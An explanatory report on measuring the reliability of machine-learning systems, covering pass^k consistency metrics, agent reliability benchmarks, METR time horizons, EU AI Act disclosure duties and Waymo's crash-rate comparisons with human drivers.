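Reporting rules help a hospital compare its own conditions with those of the test, but only for conditions that somebody thought to record. The comparison with drugs is limited because people in Cleveland and Oregon respond to a drug in broadly similar ways, while the sepsis model's performance also depends on how quickly each hospital runs its blood tests.

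### The parity argument

Supporters of machine learning can argue that a model's blind spots do not disqualify it, because people reasonably trust pulse oximeters, smoke alarms and satellite navigation, and each of these has blind spots too. Philosophers have a related debate about whether it is a double standard to demand that machines be transparent when human reasoning is often opaque.

A mistake doesn't by itself make a model unreliable, because by that standard nothing would be reliable. This parity argument doesn't establish that any particular model is reliable, which still requires somebody to state the conditions and count the failures.

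Critics can reply that the two kinds of blind spot differ. One sentence can describe the oximeter's problem with dark skin, and a doctor can see when it applies. A learned model's failure conditions are often unknown, and may have no short description even after a long search. Inception-v3 recognised a fire truck at some angles and mislabelled it a few degrees away, with no pattern that a driver could remember. The oximeter's error also tends to grow gradually with pigment, so tests on several skin tones are evidence about the tones in between. If a model can fail between two angles at which it succeeds, those successes are much weaker evidence about the angles in between.

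Developers can rarely explain a neural network's mistakes in a way that also applies to untested cases. Engineers could do this with physics once they had found the problems in older technologies, such as the effect of ice crystals on airspeed probes. Those problems were also unknown at first, and old technologies may seem to have simple failure conditions partly because investigators have had decades to find them.

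Users need to know a set of conditions in which failures are rare enough, and how to recognise those conditions, but they don't need a description of every failure. A company can restrict a pedestrian detector to daylight even if its mistakes at night follow no pattern. This works only if the model is dependable throughout the permitted conditions. For example, restricting Inception-v3 to "upright vehicles" would not have been enough if a bus on a steep hill counted as upright.

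Developers can also search for a model's failures far more easily than aircraft engineers can search for ice crystals. Alcorn and colleagues examined large numbers of poses without having to move real objects. Another protection is to have the model give no answer when its confidence is low. Inception-v3's typical confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so a cut-off between the two would have caught many errors, but not the wrong labels to which the network gave a confidence of 0.9 or more.

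These answers are convincing for a model that its owner can use only in thoroughly tested conditions, such as a camera that inspects one product on one production line. They are much less convincing for a model that accepts any image from anyone, because testers cannot sample all the inputs it might receive. Retraining also weakens the evidence gathered before it, as a repair does for ordinary software.

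### What EU law requires providers to declare

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the measures they used for it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level of accuracy.

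Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must describe the required input data and the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. If the pedestrian detector counted as high-risk, its provider would have to disclose the effect of darkness along with the 97.1 percent figure.

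None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, says the date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. A sepsis model that the law treats as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date.

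The phrase "known and foreseeable" limits what buyers will learn. Any provider can foresee that cameras will operate in the dark. But a provider will not know that tilting a fire truck by 8 degrees changes the label the model gives it unless somebody has tested for such errors, and Article 13 does not specify how thorough the testing must be.

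## How consistently language models and agents repeat a success

Inception-v3 gives the same photograph the same label every time, so a single trial shows how the network handles that image. Chatbots are less repeatable because they run on large language models, which write an answer piece by piece and usually pick each piece partly at random from the most likely candidates. A chatbot can therefore answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. This inconsistency matters more for agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, because an agent's mistake can cancel a booking or delete a file.

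### Two models that both average 90 percent

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of a set of test questions correctly. Model A always gets the same 90 percent right, while Model B has a 90 percent chance of getting each question right on any attempt. A test that asks each question only once can't distinguish them.

Researchers separate such models by repeating each task k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

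pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A model's score is the average over all tasks.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 66% |
| pass^10 | 90% | 35% |

The formula for pass^k is the same one that gave a car starter's chance of getting through a year. Any model that averages 90 percent has a pass^4 between 66 and 90 percent, and A and B are the two extremes. The more a model's failures are concentrated in a few tasks, the higher its pass^4.

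Which measure a buyer needs depends on whether anyone can check the results. A programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works should look at pass@4, and would prefer Model B. An airline whose agent issues refunds cannot pick the best of four attempts, because each attempt pays a real customer. If the requests resembled the test questions, each model would mishandle about 100 in 1,000. The airline could find out which requests Model A gets wrong and send those to its staff, but it couldn't do the same with Model B, which may fail on any kind of request.

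A model can look more consistent than it is when its consistency is estimated from a few attempts. Suppose it answers a question correctly five times out of six. A good estimate of pass^4, the probability that four attempts all succeed, is the share of possible sets of four attempts that contain only correct answers. Five of the 15 possible sets do, so the estimate is 33 percent. Raising the success rate to the fourth power, (5/6)⁴, gives 48 percent, and this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

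### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 prompts, which most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

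The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but need the same reasoning. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 79 families combine text with an image and 57 use text alone. DeepMind published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

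Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that DeepMind ran each prompt six times, without web search or code. A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if all 16 answers, four per prompt, are correct. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

DeepMind tested 18 models. On a single attempt, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of prompts correctly, its GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 96.8 percent. The five best models solved every family at least once but averaged 85.8 percent on family pass^4. Astra had the highest family pass^4, 92.4 percent. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent. The weakest model scored 18.6 percent, although it had solved 98.5 percent or more of the families at least once.

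Astra's two scores together show that its mistakes were concentrated. If every answer had the same 97.8 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right in only about 70 percent of families. Astra is therefore closer to Model A than to Model B. It answers most families correctly every time and has trouble with roughly ten.

Kelly and colleagues found that mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent and miscounted objects for 23 percent. Images appear in 58 percent of the prompts, so most errors would have come from prompts with images even if models handled images as well as text. By these figures, a prompt with an image was at least about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

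These scores don't measure everyday failure rates. In May and June 2026 the researchers tried each candidate seed prompt four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once. They also required that a failure be absurd enough to have "shock value". Such a filter can greatly increase the measured failure rate. Suppose a model always answers 9,900 of 10,000 easy questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 100. It fails 0.5 percent of the time overall. A filter that kept only the questions it failed at least once in four attempts would leave about 94 of those 100, and the model would then score about 50 percent.

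The choice of those five models may also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question that was difficult only for Google's or Anthropic's models had more chances to be included. If new models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the filter made the test slightly easier for OpenAI's. Nobody has measured this effect, and it may be negligible.

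People make mistakes on these questions too. DeepMind had four people answer each seed prompt and kept the prompt only if at least three were right. According to Faisal, they averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. The best models scored higher, though they also answered the variations. No one reported how often a person gets all 16 answers in a family right. If human mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 21 percent, but it is probably much higher because people who understand a puzzle usually keep getting it right.

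Four correct attempts also don't show that a model succeeds "every single time", which is how Rojas describes what the test checks. A model that fails a prompt once in 20 attempts on average has an 81 percent chance of answering it correctly four times in a row. Even six correct answers out of six are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39 percent on that prompt.

Rojas points out that a model with a success rate of 96 to 98 percent can still fail most tasks with many steps. At 97 percent per step, the chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is just under half. This assumes that any mistake ruins the task and that the steps are as difficult as the exam prompts. An agent that notices a failed step and repeats it will do better.

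### Four dimensions of an agent's reliability

A chatbot's count of mugs is either right or wrong, but an agent that handles refunds can pay the right amount without checking who the customer is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for such systems in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It takes these groups from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

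Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The main measure is outcome consistency,

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task adds the full amount if its runs all end the same way and nothing if exactly half of them succeed. Model A scores 1 and Model B about 0.64.

A model that fails every task on every run also scores 1, because the score is designed to measure reliability separately from accuracy. This does no harm if readers look at both, but it makes trends hard to interpret. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has improved, yet its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. If it then improves to solving the task 90 percent of the time, its score rises only to 0.64.

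Of two other consistency measures, one compares how often each kind of action occurs in different runs, and the other compares the order of the actions. A fourth measures how much resource use (cost, time or number of tool calls) varies between runs. It is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is about 0.61.

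Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when something changes:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1).

An agent that falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.75. The researchers apply this formula to three kinds of change: tool failures, rearranged data formats, and instructions reworded without altering their meaning.

Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. If cᵢ is its confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the summary measure is

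1 − (1/T) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 percent of tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence. Its confidence is correct on average, which is called calibration, and it scores 0.79. But its user can't tell which tasks to check. An agent with the same success rate that reported 95 percent confidence before its successes and 30 percent before its failures would score about 0.97. The researchers also separately measure discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures.

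Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the consequences are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall reliability score is the average of the three dimensions other than safety. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in one task in 100 would get 0.99 for safety, and the researchers did not want averaging to hide such rare disasters.

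### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. Each agent attempted every task five times.

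Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. That score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and many agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and rearranged data, but some lost much of their accuracy when given reworded instructions, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different results. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

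The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's online summary, adds that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs. A simpler possible explanation for part of this is that the formula gives a small model a perfect consistency score on hard tasks it fails every time. Comparing models with similar accuracy, or using pass^k, would show how much of the difference remains.

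The same problem helps explain why these findings differ from those of Humanity's First Exam, in which the strongest models were also by far the most consistent. Family pass^4 counts only repeated successes, and the exam's questions were so easy that nearly every model could answer them at least once. On such questions, a more capable model can improve mainly by succeeding more consistently. On GAIA's harder tasks, a better model may sometimes complete tasks that a weaker one always fails, which raises its accuracy but lowers its outcome consistency.

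Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. But agents still fail many realistic tasks, and two with the same accuracy can differ in consistency as much as Models A and B. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

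The study has considerable limits. Its two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. For each set, the researchers used a single scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its steps, and a different one might change the results. Another language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever they could, so agents at ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest. Some variation remained even so, because calculations on busy servers can round numbers slightly differently.

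The τ-bench results are based on only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as a wrong answer marked as correct. With 26 tasks, an agent's accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Removing the faulty tasks also made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that confidently solves a task seems overconfident if an error in the answer key gets it marked wrong.

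### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR, a research organisation in California, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software and related fields, then records how often an agent succeeds at each. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time people need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, which may be only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

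METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, its formula can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and b is larger if success drops off more sharply with length. Setting the probability to 80 percent gives t = h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one.

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then follows the constant failure rate law for hardware and halves with each additional length h:

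P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

The reason might be that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. The rule gives the horizon for every success rate as a fraction of the 50 percent horizon. The fraction is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, for the 80 percent horizon, about a seventh for the 90 percent horizon, and about a seventieth for the 99 percent horizon. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 percent horizon of three hours and 13 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of less than nine minutes.

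Ord found that the rule fitted METR's data from early 2025 fairly well. For later models, the 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the rule predicts. The table uses the estimates METR announced when it first tested each model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | about 1 hour | about 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
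| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | about 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 14.5 hours | about 1 hour | 4 hours 40 minutes |

Several generations of models have come out since, so the table is a better guide to how the two horizons are related than to what the best agents can now do. From the first row to the last, the 50 percent horizon grew more than fourteenfold and the 80 percent horizon about fourfold. A company that needs agents to succeed four times in five would have seen much slower progress than the 50 percent horizon suggests.

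The later figures don't settle whether Ord's rule is wrong. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and its 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon ran from 6 to 98 hours. Even at the lower end, the 80 percent horizon would be about a sixth of the 50 percent horizon, well below a third.

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a constant risk within each task could also produce this pattern. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every hour of task length on half of the tasks and with every 16 hours on the other half. Over all the tasks, its 50 percent horizon is about three hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 40 minutes, or 22 percent of the 50 percent horizon. As with vacuum tubes, the average risk falls with time because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early.

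Because of this mixture, the horizon alone can't predict repeated success. An agent that succeeds at half of all four-hour tasks might solve the same half every time or have an even chance at each. The 50 percent horizon is the same in both cases, but pass^4 is 50 percent in the first and about 6 percent in the second. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and usually automatic scoring, so the horizons may be shorter for office work with a vague goal and a result that a colleague has to judge.

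### Does the engineering definition apply to agents?

Rabanser and colleagues call their measures a "working operationalization" and do not claim to redefine reliability. They accept the engineering definition but argue that it can't yet be applied to agents because three of its requirements are unclear.

Failure is hard to define for an agent because it can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. For example, it may change a booking correctly but skip the identity check because the caller mentioned a booking reference. An agent also has no fixed operational profile, the mix of demands over which a failure rate is calculated, because it may meet any web page, tool or instruction. Its operating conditions shift whenever the surrounding software, the data or the users' habits change.

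Pan and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that an engineer "does not need a new statistical method to begin", and they adapt existing methods to AI. They recommend that a system's owner write a reliability case before giving the system more autonomy. This document sets out the intended function, the conditions, what counts as a failure, the evidence, and the changes that would require new tests. Engineers then carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard technique in which they list the ways the system could fail and the causes, warning signs and safeguards for each.

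Pan and colleagues sort agent failures by level. The model may give a wrong answer, or the agent may rely on outdated notes in its memory or keep retrying without limit. The agent may also do something it has no permission to do, even if every step makes sense. Agents that work together may pass on one another's mistakes. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the separate reliabilities of such agents, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson had found that their 27 versions of a program also tended to fail together.

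Engineers who test hardware often raise the temperature or the load to make failures appear sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three counterparts for AI: running more tasks in a given time, feeding in corrupted or hostile inputs, and making the tools fail. Such tests can reveal how an agent fails, but the failure rate under artificial stress isn't the rate in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting how often all k attempts succeed. An attempt should count as a success only if the agent leaves the correct records behind and causes no side effects.

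After release, the owner logs each failure and the exposure, which for an agent could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools counts as a repair. Engineers have to repeat the affected tests after a repair, and can compare the failure rates before and after it. Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to systems that modify themselves. Each such change would need independent testing, and a person would have to approve the important ones.

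Pan and colleagues' proposals leave much of Rabanser and colleagues' objection unanswered. Pan and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition of failure for AI. Many reports describe agents' mistakes, but few include the number of tasks the agents attempted, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues take their worked example of field data from driverless cars, whose makers report the miles driven, because they know of no comparable public record for agents.

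The disagreement is therefore mostly about the order of work. Rabanser and colleagues want researchers to measure what they can now and work out the formal definitions alongside, while Pan and colleagues want each owner to write the definitions first. Rabanser and colleagues say they agree with the direction of a more formal approach but not its sequencing, and they point out that software reliability engineering also began with counts of defects, before it had a theory.

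How fully an owner can specify an agent's reliability depends on the agent's job. An airline can state that its refund agent fails if it pays the wrong amount, pays the wrong person or skips the identity check. The airline can use last year's requests as an operational profile, fix the model version and limit the agent's tools. It can then test the agent on 3,000 past requests drawn at random. If the agent handles all of them correctly, the rule of three supports a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 for that mix of requests. The engineering definition of reliability applies here unchanged. Nobody can draw such a sample for a general assistant that will attempt whatever its users type, so a single reliability figure would describe only the test set.

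Even the airline's figure could soon be out of date. Customers may write differently to a machine than they did to the staff, which is a case of distribution shift. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version at short notice, and the count of clean requests must then restart, as it does after a repair to ordinary software.

The airline would also have to decide how to count requests that the agent passes to a person. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system asks for help because it lacks the information to answer. That is sensible if the alternative is a confident mistake, but an agent that referred every request to staff would have a perfect record and save no work. The airline therefore needs a second figure for unnecessary referrals, just as a factory needs one for false alarms.

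The acceptable failure rate depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A programmer who reads each suggestion before using it can discard the bad ones. If the refund agent has the same success rate and handles 1,000 requests a day without review, about 100 customers a day will get the wrong result.

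## Driverless cars: crash rates within defined driving conditions

Driverless cars have a public record of how much they have been used, which AI agents mostly lack. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Federal regulators collect reports of the crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. The cars rely heavily on machine learning, but they drive only in conditions the company has chosen, so researchers can specify nearly every part of a reliability claim.

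### Where the cars may drive

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels in its standard J3016. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road. A Level 4 car does all the driving and can bring itself to a safe stop without help, but only within stated conditions, known as its operational design domain. These can include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund.

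Waymo offers rides at all hours in more than ten American cities, within a set service area for each. Its driverless cars stayed off freeways until at least the end of 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo has since been adding freeways city by city, and in August 2026 it announced driverless tests on Dallas freeways, the last step before carrying passengers on them. The five areas in Waymo's safety data get no appreciable snow, so the data can't show how well the cars drive in it. In July the company said it would soon start operating driverless cars in Denver, where snow is common.

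A service area is easy to recognise in advance, but conditions inside it can change within minutes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If a domain includes a freeway, it also includes the nights when workers close a lane, unless the operator can keep the cars away then.

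### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They started from a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with miles in place of trials, showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet does no worse takes

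2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to show that their death rate is below a limit. Measuring the rate itself requires far more driving. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths, so a margin of 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

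Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At Waymo's stated pace of more than 4 million miles a week, the total would have reached roughly 360 million by early December.

Waymo's mileage does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which allows no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The national death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Waymo does not yet compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers, because it considers its mileage too low.

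The target also depends on which human drivers the cars have to match. Based on figures in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the national death rate has ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.4 the required distance falls to 214 million miles. Rates vary much more between cities. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), drivers on roads other than freeways have fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston. A national average overstates the risk in Boston threefold, so showing that the cars match Boston's drivers would take about three times as many miles without a fatal crash as showing that they match the average.

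### Injury crashes in five cities

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide usable evidence sooner. The table gives Waymo's results for 271.3 million miles on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the figures for human drivers are exact.

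| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's injury rate differs little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is 90 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65 percent lower in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates in the two cities differ.

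Results also vary by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. Human drivers would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48 percent, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues, who separated the striking vehicle from the struck one over an earlier 50 million miles, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars have less control over the drivers behind them, who ran into them 40 percent less often, although the 95 percent interval for that figure just includes no difference.

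### Building the human baseline

Nobody records every mile and every crash of human drivers, so researchers have to estimate how often human drivers crash. Waymo counts police-reported, non-freeway crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and divides that count by official estimates of the miles people drove on the same kinds of road. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most, which are often dense and have higher crash rates.

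Crashes must also be counted by vehicle, because miles are. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would overstate the danger of the company's cars relative to human drivers by almost 80%.

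Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it counts every 68 reported human crashes as 100. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 74 percent instead of 82. It does not correct the figures for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, so its cars may look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

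Crash rates also vary with time of day, and the figures in the table do not adjust for this. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and does adjust for it. All the named authors work for Waymo or worked for it on earlier studies. They combined 2023 crash records with hourly traffic data for the counties that include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared the results with data from 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed two to six times as often per mile as their average, and Waymo does a much larger share of its driving at night than they do.

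Human drivers whose driving was spread across the same places and hours as Waymo's would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties. Compared with this adjusted human rate, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent interval, 77 to 88), 86 percent fewer airbag crashes (80 to 93) and 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78 to 100). Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69 and 75 percent.

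### What counts as a crash

Until June 2025, American regulators required companies to report any contact between a driverless car and something else, however slight. Waymo calculates that 41 percent of its reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. People rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, so comparing all these reports with police records of human drivers' crashes would make robotaxis look worse than they are.

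Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a human driver up to 2024. Their crash record can look worse or better than that of human drivers in the same areas, who had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

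| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported contacts on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Certainly or possibly worth reporting to police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Certainly worth reporting to police | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row, which has a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) had met the same problem in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*. They found clear reductions in injury crashes and police-reported crashes, but the result was inconclusive when they counted crashes with any property damage.

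The choice of area can affect the result as much as the definition of a crash. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes only 35 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 76 percent below. Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes at 90 percent. Its baseline for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's baseline would still be about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's choice gives a better forecast for those streets, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model of how dangerous each part of the city is.

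### Objections to the comparison

Human crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe", because the average reflects how people drive, not how well they could. Waymo answers that the average driver is the status quo, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. As a rough check, if impaired and inattentive drivers caused half of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers, the other drivers would have had 29 over the full distance, and Waymo's three would still be 90 percent fewer. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

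Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the middle row of the table, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as crashes with injuries, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

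Waymo also has an obvious interest in its own figures. Outsiders can check its crash counts because it publishes the list of cases behind them, and Teoh and colleagues reached broadly similar results with a different method. They judged that Waymo's car was clearly or possibly the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter reviewed individual reports of 78 later crashes that caused an injury or opened an airbag. Both reviews depend on descriptions written by the companies, and nearly all those in Teoh and colleagues' sample had passages blacked out. The mileage figures come only from Waymo. Other American operators publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them, and Waymo's rate is not evidence of how safe their cars are.

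Streetsblog SF (2026) objects that collision counts leave out robotaxis that park in bike lanes, block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. Collecting data over more miles can't resolve this objection, because these events are counted only if they lead to a collision.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, began an investigation after a driverless Waymo car drove around such a bus as children were getting off. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before.

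NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, describes the cause. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

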